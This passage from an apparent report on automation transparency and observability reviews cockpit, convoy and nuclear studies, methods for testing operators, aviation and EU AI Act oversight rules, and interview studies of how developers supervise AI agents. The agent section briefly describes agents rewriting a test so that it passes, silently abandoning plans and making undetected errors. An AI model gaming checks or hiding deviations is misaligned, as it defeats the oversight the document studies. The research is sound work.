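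### Convoys and ambiguous details

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, examined complacency, the tendency to let the automation's decision stand without checking it. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while also watching for threats and answering messages. From time to time a program recommended a different route, and separate groups of participants saw different amounts of its reasoning:

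- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation and a reason, such as dense fog in the area
- the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour

In the first of two experiments, participants had information about their current route but none about the alternative. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who did not. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit. Participants could not tell whether fog reported an hour earlier was still there. Wright and colleagues concluded that ambiguous information had encouraged complacency.

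According to Bhaskara, the group of participants that accepted the fewest wrong recommendations also gave the software the lowest ratings for trust and usability. A designer who chose among the three displays by user preference would have rejected the best one.

In the second experiment, participants could see events on both routes, and the program's reasons had little effect on complacency. This makes sense, since people who can see the facts have less need for the program's account of them. Showing the age of the report again seemed to do harm, as participants performed worse and decided more quickly.

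### Professional operators

Students in short experiments may not behave like people who supervise automation for a living. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments on nuclear plant control. They found that transparency helped when the automation ran individual components. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), apparently referring to the same work in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, say that operators supervised better when they could see which automatic components were running, how these worked and how they affected one another.

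The third experiment did not repeat this success. In it, the automation carried out procedures that normally require an operator to perform many steps. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can make up for hidden automation at the level of components, but that designers should be cautious about assuming the same for more independent agents. Findings about a valve controller may therefore not apply to a system that pursues a goal through a long series of actions.

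Results from other professions mostly favour transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The paper on the 2024 trial lists this experiment, along with studies of soldiers and of people supervising automated cars, among those that generally support the claim that transparency improves performance.

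### What the reviews found

Bhaskara reviewed the five studies available in 2017. Showing the automation's reasons generally improved decisions, but adding predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve them further. Of the three studies that measured response time, only one found an increase, in one of its two experiments. None of the three that measured workload found a difference.

The evidence has grown since then. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) is a systematic review of experiments in safety-critical work, and Sargent and colleagues (2023) statistically combined the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis. According to the 2024 trial, these and other reviews found that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing their decisions or adding to their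 perceived workload.

That conclusion is useful, but an overall accuracy score can hide how often people reject wrong advice, which matters most for safety. If three quarters of the advice in an experiment is correct, three quarters of the score depends on accepting good advice. A display can therefore raise the score considerably without helping anyone catch a mistake. Designers should look for the rejection rate for wrong advice, which many studies do not report separately. Only two of Bhaskara's five studies measured it, and one of those combined it with the acceptance of correct advice.

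In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe doubt that the experiments validate the three-level model. They found that researchers had designed different screens for the same levels, even within the laboratory that developed the model. For instance, Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty to the reasons, Selkowitz and colleagues added predicted outcomes before uncertainty, and Wright and colleagues added the age of a report. Bhaskara has to group all of these additions under "high transparency", although a result for one is little evidence about the others.

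The effects on trust were just as inconsistent. In Mercado's experiment, trust in the software's choices rose significantly only when the display included uncertainty. In Selkowitz's, showing reasons and predicted outcomes together raised trust, but the gain was not significant when the display also included uncertainty.

### Why reasons sometimes fail to help

In a December 2025 talk, Woods reported that AI explanation did not improve "joint performance", meaning the performance of people and software together. He also reported that AI support helped in some cases and harmed in others as the difficulty of the problems varied. His slide doesn't give the study, task or number of participants. The result may come from Rayo and Morey, because Woods mentions their work on testing people and machines together just before presenting it. Without those details, the result adds little to the evidence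 from the experiments above, though it agrees with several of them.

One possible explanation is that people do not have time to read the reasons. Laboratory results give this limited support. In an experiment Wright and colleagues published in 2015, participants who saw the reasons for suggested routes spent longer at each checkpoint. Those who also saw predictions used more fuel than those who saw the reasons alone. But most studies found no delay, and the students in the 2024 trial were faster with the fuller display, possibly because its graphs left them less arithmetic to do.

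But those students had only one task. Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 experiment in a nuclear control room simulator in which information about the automation's inner workings overloaded operators and distracted them from their main work. So reading time probably matters more for a busy operator than the averages suggest.

Undue trust is another possible explanation. It fits the 2021 experiment in which people rejected wrong advice less often, and the finding by Gegoff and colleagues that a fuller display did not help people catch mistakes by software they knew to be highly reliable. It does not fit the experiments by Mercado and Wright, in which reasons made people more likely to reject wrong advice. Reasons do not seem to produce undue trust by themselves, but they may when people already expect the advice to be right and treat the presence of a reason as proof that the advice has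 been checked.

The best-fitting explanation is that many of the reasons shown do not help the user spot errors. Mercado's participants could compare a short list of factors with a message they had just read. In the 2024 trial, the evidence of a mistake was on the screen, but to find it the students had to check several symbols and numbers against the map in under 25 seconds. By Woods and Sarter's definition, they had data about the mistake but not much observability. Wright's participants had nothing to check the age of the report against.

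This comparison is between experiments that differ in many other ways. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice with reasons that contain the same mistake, and vary only how much work it takes to find the mistake.

Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues (2013) that had a similar result. People made better judgments when the display showed the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading graphically than when it showed the automation's estimate of probability, with or without the logic behind that estimate.

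At a 2019 National Academies panel, Emilie Roth, a specialist in how people work with software, mentioned successful systems whose methods are opaque to their users but which give them enough context to judge the proposed solution for themselves. For example, a dispatcher can see that a route passes through a storm without knowing how the program found it. This approach also does not depend on whether the system's stated reasons are true, which is a particular concern with language models.

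### Choosing what to show

Whether reasons are worth showing depends partly on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that they raise the acceptance of correct advice by h percentage points and of wrong advice by f points. Let p be the probability that the advice is wrong, D the cost of rejecting correct advice and M the cost of accepting wrong advice. The reasons do more good than harm if:

(1 − p) × h × D > p × f × M

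In an invented example where one recommendation in ten is wrong and both h and f are 5 points, showing the reasons is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does less than nine times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. That is surely true of a film recommendation. For a convoy, the same display would be a poor choice, because rejecting a good route may mean a ten-minute delay, while accepting a bad one may mean losing a vehicle. If f is zero or negative, as it seems to have been in the 2024 trial and in Mercado's experiment, showing the reasons is worthwhile by this test however the two harms compare, though the reasons may still take up time and space on the screen.

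How much reasoning to show also depends on when the supervisor needs it. Endsley, also on the 2019 panel, distinguished transparency, which supports decisions as events unfold, from explanations of how a system reached a conclusion, which often come too late and are both vague and complicated. A supervisor may need such an explanation during training or after an incident, but it does not have to be on the screen in an emergency.

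These considerations lead to the following rule.

| Situation | What to show |
|---|---|
| The supervisor never has to step in | Nothing in normal operation |
| The supervisor has only seconds to decide | The action and its predicted outcome, with the reason available afterwards |
| There is time, and the supervisor can check the reason | A short reason, next to the information that would confirm or contradict it |
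| There is time, the supervisor cannot check the reason, and a mistake would be cheap | The action and its predicted outcome, with the reason on request |
| There is time, the supervisor cannot check the reason, and a mistake would be serious | The evidence and its known gaps, with an independent check before the action goes ahead |

Skraaning and colleagues give electronic stability control in cars as an example of the first situation. It corrects a skid faster than a driver could, and describing each correction would only distract the driver. They note that Boeing treated MCAS on the 737 MAX the same way, as a function that would work reliably in the background. Boeing had considered early on a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed. But Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to stop a malfunction, so MCAS did not fit the first situation.

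The 737-300's switch from Vertical Speed to Level Change belongs in the third row if the pilot has a moment to look. "Climb too steep for available thrust" would be enough explanation, and the airspeed reading beside it would let the pilot check it. A full account of the mode logic would take longer to read and would not make checking easier.

The last row is the hardest to satisfy, because an independent check takes time and money and may cancel much of the benefit of automating the task. A more detailed explanation may not be an adequate substitute. In the 2024 trial, it made people faster and more trusting, but they accepted as much of the wrong advice as before. If no independent check is practical, it is safer to limit the automation to actions that somebody can undo.

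## Testing observability with operators and meeting the rules

A designer can answer every question on the list, pass every calculation and choose the reasons carefully, and still not know whether a busy operator will notice when the automation does something unexpected. The most direct way to find out is to let operators use the system in a simulator and surprise them. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

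1. Choose events from the list of requirements, and write down in advance what someone who understood the automation would do in each.
2. Build the events into a normal task, with the usual distractions.
3. Introduce at least one event without any hint, and record when each operator notices it.
4. At other moments, ask what the automation is doing and what it will do next.
5. Repeat the test with the existing display or a rival design, using different operators.

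### Building the scenario

Sarter and Woods's experiment with 20 Boeing 737-300 pilots, which included the aborted take-off, is a good model for testing observability because they planned it around known problems. They had already surveyed pilots and watched them in training. They then worked with a flight instructor to turn each kind of difficulty into an event or question on a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of the pilots had flown the aircraft in airline service, and six had almost finished training for it.

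The instructor sat in the second seat and also played air traffic control. An observer sat behind them with a sheet showing the ways each event might unfold, and recorded what the pilot did. In one event, the instructor pulled on the control column during a climb, which changed the vertical mode. The pilot then had to work out whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude. During quiet parts of the flight, the researchers asked about situations that would have taken too long to simulate.

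Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering an altitude restriction. The pilots did much worse in less familiar situations.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort the take-off at 40 knots? | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which would have pushed the thrust levers forward again |
| Which mode labels will appear during the take-off roll? | 15 could not name both of the important ones |
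| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 15 did not know the altitude |
| How do you leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's guidance beams? | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| What happens if you ask for too steep a climb in Vertical Speed mode? | 11 could not say, including all 6 who were still in training |

A test of routine tasks would have missed most of these problems. But the table mainly measures what pilots knew, and a pilot who cannot predict a mode change might still notice it on a good display. To test the display, the researcher has to trigger an event and wait to see whether the pilot notices it.

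Sarter and Woods did this when they switched off the simulated radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at that display. The researchers concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a problem. They did not measure the delays precisely, so they could not say how long a typical pilot took.

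Tests of more capable automation need different scenarios. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, tested pilots in a full simulated flight on the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. Pilots still made mode errors and met automation surprises. They also had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought the system's greater independence and more closely connected parts might be the cause. A test of such a system should therefore include events where the operator has to stop the automation, as well as tasks where the operator gives it instructions.

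### Recording when people notice

The experiment by Johnson and Pritchett, in which most pilots failed to catch a wrong descent mode in time, shows how to hide the purpose of a test. The 12 airline pilots believed the study was about landing in poor visibility with a head-up display, which projects flight information onto glass in front of the windscreen. The researchers told them to expect five approaches and said the aim was to learn when pilots would take manual control. The pilots called out their autopilot settings to an experimenter, who typed them in. On the fourth approach, the experimenter deliberately entered the wrong mode.

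The pilots had asked for a descent angle of 3.2 degrees, but the aircraft began to descend at 3,200 feet per minute. The original A320 control panel showed "-32" for both, next to a small label for the mode. (A later modification shows the descent rate with four digits.)

| Response | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Noticed at once and asked for the correct mode | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
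| Took manual control about 500 feet above the ground | 6 |
| Did nothing before the simulated aircraft hit the ground | 4 |

All 12 pilots were confused and worried by the growing speed and rate of descent. Some asked for the speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, still believing that the autopilot was controlling the angle. Only the pilot who responded at once recognized that the autopilot was in the wrong mode.

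For each event, a tester should therefore record when the operator first suspects a problem, when they correctly explain what the automation is doing, and when they take an action that works. If the tester recorded only the first of these, the pilots who asked for speed brakes would count as successes. It also helps to record what alerted the operator, because a pilot who notices the problem from the aircraft's behaviour has recovered from the surprise without help from the mode display.

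None of these pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display in service, so the results do not show how often A320 crews would make the same mistake. They also could not set the panel themselves, so they had less chance to see the wrong mode being entered.

### Noticing what nobody was looking for

A display passes Woods and Sarter's critical test of observability if it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. To check this, a tester has to see whether an operator who is busy with something else notices an event, such as a mode change, without help. Asking "What mode is the autopilot in?" or briefing the operator about mode changes would defeat the purpose, because the operator would then know where to look.

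The hardest test uses events that the display's designers did not have in mind. If they built a side view of the vertical path to help pilots catch missed descents, a tester could leave the speed brakes extended or enter an altitude restriction at the wrong point on the route. Pilots may notice these problems too if the display shows how the aircraft's path relates to the plan, but probably not if it only flashes when a descent is late. Someone outside the design team should choose the events, since designers are likely to think first of the problems they have already solved.

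Operators become more watchful after the first surprise, so each operator can give only one or two trustworthy results. Johnson and Pritchett used a single event after three normal approaches. People in a simulator tend to expect trouble even before the first surprise, so operators will probably miss more in daily work than in the test.

The tester also needs flights on which nothing goes wrong, because otherwise a display that makes operators suspicious all the time would appear to work very well. Some operators will notice an event with any display, so the important result is how many more notice it with the new display than with the old one.

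### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Questions can test much more of what operators understand than an unannounced event, which shows only whether they noticed that event. The best-known questioning method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks operators what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then checks their answers against the simulator's record.

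The random timing keeps people from preparing, and blanking the displays keeps them from looking up the answers. But blanking the displays also makes SAGAT partly a memory test. A pilot who does not remember a label but could find and understand it in half a second scores as unaware. A very readable display could lower the scores, because people have less reason to memorise what they can easily look up. The stops also interrupt the work, and after the first few, participants may start memorising what they expect to be asked next.

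Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative for air traffic controllers, the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM. The simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. A signal alerts the operator to a waiting question, and the operator accepts it when ready. The time taken to accept is a rough measure of workload. The time from hearing the question to answering it correctly shows how hard it was to find or work out the answer, which is close to what Woods and Sarter mean by observability.

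SPAM's main weakness is that its questions change what people look at. "Is the autothrottle controlling the speed?" is a useful hint to a pilot who has missed a mode change. Answering is also an extra task that a busy operator may put off, leaving the answers slowest or missing at the moments the tester most wants to know about.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced event | Finding out whether people notice a change without help | Gives only one or two results per person |
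| SAGAT | Finding out what people remember and expect | Interrupts the work and depends on memory |
| SPAM | Measuring how quickly people can get an answer from the display | Draws attention to the subject of the question |

A test can combine these methods, as long as any questions about the automation come after the unannounced event.

With either SAGAT or SPAM, it is better to ask operators what will happen next than which mode is active. The Asiana pilots could have named the autothrottle's mode correctly and still have misunderstood it, but the question "What will the airspeed be in 30 seconds?" would have exposed the mistake.

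### Comparing two displays

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, used a version of SAGAT to test a new mode annunciator for the MD-11 airliner. The new annunciator showed the aircraft's objective, whereas the existing one showed how the automation was controlling the aircraft.

An MD-11 may be above its planned descent path because air traffic control kept it high. It then speeds up to return to the path quickly. At other times, the planned path is too steep, so the aircraft holds its speed until the path flattens out. The pilot needs to know which is happening, because an aircraft that started down late is more likely to miss an altitude restriction. The existing annunciator showed "PITCH" and "IDLE" in both cases, and only the target speed differed. The new one showed "LATE DESCENT" in the first case and "DESCENT OVERSPEED" in the second.

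Feary and colleagues had 27 MD-11 pilots fly a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. One group used the existing annunciator, another used it after about two hours of training on vertical navigation, and a third had the same training and used the new annunciator. The researchers stopped the flight at eight fixed points rather than random ones, and left the main display on because pilots can look at it in real life. At each stop, the pilots marked on a form what the aircraft was doing and what it would do after a given change. They also used sliding strips to show what the annunciator would display next.

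| Correct answers | Existing display | Existing display and training | New display and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the aircraft is doing now | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Which altitude it will aim for next | 64% | 79% | 96% |
| What the annunciator will show next | 79% | 86% | 91% |

The differences between the first and last columns were statistically significant. Training alone did not produce a significant improvement. The group with the new display did well even though it had the least experience on the MD-11, which was probably a disadvantage. It averaged 604 hours, compared with 1,672 for the group with neither training nor the new display.

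However, the test favoured the new display. As Feary and colleagues acknowledge, the form used the same names for the aircraft's behaviour as the new annunciator did, so pilots without that annunciator had to translate. To predict the next annunciator labels, pilots with the new display chose one description, while the others chose two control modes. A fairer test would use questions whose answers don't appear word for word on either display, such as "Will the aircraft meet the next altitude restriction?"

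The experiment also had no group that used the new display without training, so it cannot show whether the display would help by itself. The pilots knew they would face questions about the automation, so the results show that they understood it better but not that they would notice an unexpected change sooner.

### How many crews are enough

If each crew has a probability p of missing an event, the probability that all n crews notice it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one crew in four would miss a certain mode change. The probability that ten crews all catch it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, so ten crews are usually enough to reveal a problem this common.

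They are not enough to show that a problem is rare. If no crew misses the event, the tester can calculate the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result. The usual choice is the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 crews this gives about 14 percent, so a manufacturer that sees no misses in the test still cannot rule out that about one crew in seven would miss the event in service. Dividing 3 by the number of crews gives a quick approximation.

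| Crews tested | Crews that missed the event | Upper bound on the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Few projects can test 299 crews. Giving 20 crews 15 events each is not an adequate substitute, because a crew that misses one event may be more likely to miss others, and all the crews will soon start to expect the events. The calculation also assumes that the crews are typical, so results from 20 test pilots would be weak evidence of how newly trained first officers would perform.

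But a small test can give strong evidence that a display is bad. Eleven of Johnson and Pritchett's 12 pilots never identified the wrong mode. By the same 95 percent standard, the true failure rate for similar pilots in that simulator was at least 66 percent.

Comparing two displays can take many crews. If the old display has a miss rate of 60 percent and the new one 20 percent, a test needs about 23 crews for each display to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If the rates are 25 and 10 percent, it needs about 100 for each. Measuring how long people take to notice often requires fewer crews, because it also distinguishes a two-second delay from a thirty-second one.

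For rare, dangerous events, a simulator test can find serious faults, but it can't prove that the display alone is safe enough. The designer also needs a safeguard that works if the crew notices nothing.

### Expert review

Simulator time is expensive, so it makes sense to remove obvious faults first through a heuristic review, in which experts compare a design with a short list of general principles. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, December 2025) provides such a list for work that people and machines do together, which ordinary usability checklists largely leave out.

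| Purpose | Heuristic | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting events | 1. Identifiable and distinguishable signals | Each signal stands out from others that may be present |
| | 2. Emergent patterns | Abnormal situations look different at a glance |
| Making sense of them | 3. Display matches real-world complexity and uncertainty | Complex, uncertain situations get graphs that stay in view, not just a number or an icon |
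| | 4. Data in context | Present values appear with past, expected and related ones |
| Adapting | 5. Minimum viable assertiveness | The system interrupts no more than it has to |
| | 6. Defer to people | Users can take full control |
| | 7. Modulating involvement | Users have the time and means to do more or less of the work themselves |
| Shifting perspective | 8. Big picture and details | Both are visible together |
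| | 9. Fluid shifts between perspectives | Users can change views without losing their place |
| Coordinating | 10. Global explanations | Users can learn what data the system has, how it generally uses them and when it fails |
| | 11. Local explanations | Users can see why it made this decision |
| | 12. Clear modes and mode changes | The display shows the mode, its goals and what will end it |
| | 13. Predictable behaviour | Users can tell what the system will do next |
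| | 14. Conveying anomaly and misalignment | Users can see when the system has misread the world, even if it cannot detect this itself |

Jalaeian and colleagues began with 120 articles on subjects such as display design, psychology and computer science, and drew up a list of heuristics, or requirements for machines. Eight practitioners used these to evaluate five designs. The researchers revised the list, and 13 other practitioners, with one to 25 years of experience, then each evaluated two technologies. They rated each heuristic from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied"), gave a reason and commented on the wording. The researchers then revised the list again.

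A design team can use the same rating method. Several reviewers should work separately, because a disagreement between them often means that something in the design is unclear. The Boeing 777's "HOLD" label, for example, would rate poorly on heuristic 12 because it doesn't show the mode's goal or what will end the mode.

Heuristic 14 is the most demanding because the software cannot report an error it has not detected. The display therefore has to show the system's interpretation next to independent information. The 737 MAX display, for example, could have shown the two angle-of-attack readings side by side and clearly marked which one MCAS was using.

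The heuristics can also conflict. A stronger signal is easier to detect, but it does more harm when it is wrong. The list has no formula for weighing the two, so reviewers have to decide which matters more for a particular task.

Jalaeian and colleagues write that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. The two rounds with practitioners improved the wording and usability of the list but did not show that highly rated designs cause fewer surprises. Those designs therefore still need to be tested with operators, though a low rating is a good reason to look more closely at a design.

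### What the cockpit rules require

Aviation regulators have turned parts of this research into law. The European rule CS 25.1302 dates from 2007, and the US rule 14 CFR 25.1302, which is nearly the same, took effect in 2013. They cover the equipment that pilots of large aircraft use from their seats. A manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks that the equipment is for. In particular:

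- Information must be clear, unambiguous and accessible in a way that suits the urgency of the task.
- Crews must be able to tell what effect their own actions have had, if safety depends on it.
- The equipment's behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous wherever it matters to the operation, and must allow the crew to intervene.
- The equipment must help crews manage the errors that one can reasonably expect, as far as this is practicable.

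Indirect mode changes fall mainly under the third requirement because they are not effects of the crew's latest action. A separate rule on autopilots and related systems, 25.1329, more specifically requires the cockpit to indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions between modes, and the position of a switch does not count as an indication.

Neither rule sets a maximum miss rate. A manufacturer agrees with the regulator on how to show compliance, and official guidance lists several kinds of evidence: similarity to an approved system, a description of the design, calculation or analysis, evaluations with people in mock-ups or simulators, and formal tests. The more novel, complex or interconnected a system is, the more evidence the regulator is likely to want. This flexibility is sensible, since a reading light does not need a simulator study, but it leaves a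 lot to judgment.

New rules also do not automatically apply to old designs. A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft type can often keep using parts of the earlier certification standard.

After the two 737 MAX accidents, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. They must also disclose how the autopilot and autothrottle work and how the cockpit indicates their modes. The manuals have to describe any such system and what to do when it malfunctions, so pilots should know about a function like MCAS before they have to deal with it.

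The Act also made a modern alerting system a condition for certifying new airliner types from the end of 2022. The system must distinguish warnings from less urgent messages and help the crew decide what to deal with first. Congress later exempted aircraft whose applications were already under way, notably the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10, but required safety improvements to the MAX, including a better way to check the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings.

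These changes directly address what the MAX crews lacked. Disclosure gives pilots and regulators the facts, but a manufacturer still has to test whether crews can use them to diagnose a similar failure in time with several alarms going off.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a broader requirement. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

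- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene or stop it safely

The first three concern observability and how people use what they see. The last two concern directability.

The Act does not define "effectively". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests judging oversight by whether it reduces risk, and argues that the person responsible needs four things. "Epistemic access" means knowing enough about the system's state, the risks and the effects of possible interventions. "Causal power" means being able to make a real difference, which a broken stop button would not provide. The person also needs enough self-control to stay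 attentive and act, and must want to reduce the risk.

These conditions are a useful check on a design that meets the letter of Article 14. The supervisor of a fleet of driverless vehicles may have a clear display and a working stop button, but the job may be too dull for anyone to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues would not call that effective oversight. They also note that research on human oversight has had mixed results, so a company should not assume that adding a person makes a system safe.

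For most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider assesses compliance itself. It also keeps technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the oversight measures. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and regulated products. A system that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

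Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products it covers. It does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws. Acting independently does not by itself make an AI agent high-risk. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that books business trips.

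Like the cockpit rules, Article 14 sets no minimum level of performance for the people who supervise a system. A provider could claim compliance by pointing to a dashboard and a stop button. The provider would have much better evidence if it tested typical users with unannounced errors and reported how many errors they caught, how long they took and how many people took part.

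## Supervising AI agents: plans, activity logs and reports

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose AI agents ran for anything from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One researcher left an agent to work on an experiment and found by accident that it had set a limit of 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another agent invalidated a whole experiment with one incorrect condition in its code, and the researcher caught the error only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

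Agents usually keep an activity log, a step-by-step record of their messages, tool calls and results. Evidence of both mistakes was therefore probably available, but the researchers had no easy way to find it.

### How agents differ from cockpit automation

Wiener's questions apply to agents with little change, but the answers come from different places.

| Question | What a pilot can use | What an agent's supervisor can use | What is often missing |
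|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | The mode annunciator and the instruments | The latest entries in the activity log | How the step fits into the whole task |
| Why is it doing that? | Knowledge of the mode's rules | The agent's explanation or reasoning text | A way to check the explanation |
| What will it do next? | Armed modes and the planned route | The plan, if there is one | The choices that the plan leaves open |
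| How did it get into this state? | Memory of recent mode changes | The whole log | The few earlier choices that matter |
| How do I make it do something else? | Another mode or a new target | A new instruction, an edited plan or a stop button | The effect on work already done |

A pilot can learn the rules for each of an airliner's 25 or so modes, but an AI agent has no comparable list of modes. A label such as "Editing files" shows the agent's current activity but not its purpose. The agent might be correcting a mistake, rewriting a test so that it passes, or deleting something it has classified as unnecessary.

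An agent's goals are also much less specific than an autopilot's. A pilot sets an altitude of 29,000 feet, whereas an agent's supervisor may type "find out why customers are leaving". The agent then has to decide who counts as a customer, how long someone must be inactive to have left, and what to do with incomplete records. The supervisor therefore needs to ask, as pilots rarely had to, what the automation has decided that the instructions didn't specify.

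Unlike an autopilot, whose rules stay the same throughout a flight, an agent may not even decide consistently. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer whose agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere.

The volume of work is another difference. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to read and judge each one, reviewing an hour's work takes 67 minutes, so the supervisor keeps falling further behind. Ten such agents produce about 11 hours of reading every hour. A supervisor who spends ten minutes an hour checking one agent can read 30 of its 200 actions. If only one of the 200 matters and the supervisor picks at random, the chance of seeing it is 15 percent.

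Supervising an AI agent is easier than supervising an aircraft's automation in one respect, because the agent can often stop and wait. A developer can pause a coding agent, inspect the files and restore an earlier version, whereas a crew cannot halt an aircraft in flight to read about its automation. Pausing doesn't help once a payment or an email has gone out, so the supervisor needs to see those actions before they happen.

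### How people supervise agents in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and all but one used agents several times a week. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never read its reasoning on their own initiative. They put much more effort into preparing the task and reviewing the result.

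Preparation included listing things the agent must never delete, writing standing instructions about the project and agreeing on a plan. The developers also split large jobs into small pieces that an agent finished quickly and that were fairly easy to check, which partly explains why they didn't watch. The finding may therefore not hold for jobs that take all night, although people are even less likely to watch those continuously. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, so the study may partly reflect one company's habits.

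Another set of interviews seems to contradict it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users at a large technology company, including designers and researchers as well as engineers. Ten said they often watched an agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. But their waits lasted only from 15 seconds to several minutes, which made watching feasible, and 11 of the 12 also switched to other work while waiting. Watching occasionally helped. One participant saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But participants mostly found the record of the agent's work illegible, and one regularly missed the moment the agent finished despite watching for it.

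Both studies suggest that people don't get much from watching a raw log. They may not review it thoroughly afterwards either. Of 14 researchers in a later study by Suh and colleagues, 13 said they normally skimmed an agent's output for what looked important, and only two read it from beginning to end.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use when reviewing:

- They check the agent's plan and assume that it did what the plan describes.
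- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They glance over the changes, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
- They trust the agent in areas they don't know well. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

Participants differed in how closely they checked an agent's work. One read and approved every line of code because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Others were content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

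The shortcuts resemble a pilot's habit of watching the airspeed instead of the mode annunciator. They take little effort and catch many problems, but fail when the result looks right for the wrong reason. One researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan, but later found an error in how the agent had carried it out.

Developers are aware of this risk. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system for overseeing coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. But most did not want to supervise constantly. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

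### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

A plan is much shorter than a log, and the supervisor can read it while changes are still easy to make. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can browse the web, write and run code, and handle files. Before starting, it proposes a numbered list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes or accept them. While the agent works, the user can follow its progress through the steps, pause it or take over its browser.

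If the agent concludes that the plan no longer works, it goes back to planning and asks the user to approve a new version. This is useful because an agent that abandons its plan without telling the user causes much the same trouble as an indirect mode change in a cockpit.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of problems that require web searches, files and calculation. It completed 30.3 percent on its own. The completion rate rose to 51.9 percent when they added a simulated user, a language model with access to a human-written solution plan for each question, although the system asked for help in only 10 percent of the tasks.

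That is a large gain, but it shows the value of a well-informed helper more than that of oversight. In 18 percent of the tasks, the agent had not produced a final answer and the simulated user supplied it. A real supervisor rarely has a solution plan and may not notice that the agent needs help. The experiment used language models from 2024, so its completion rates do not show what agents can do now.

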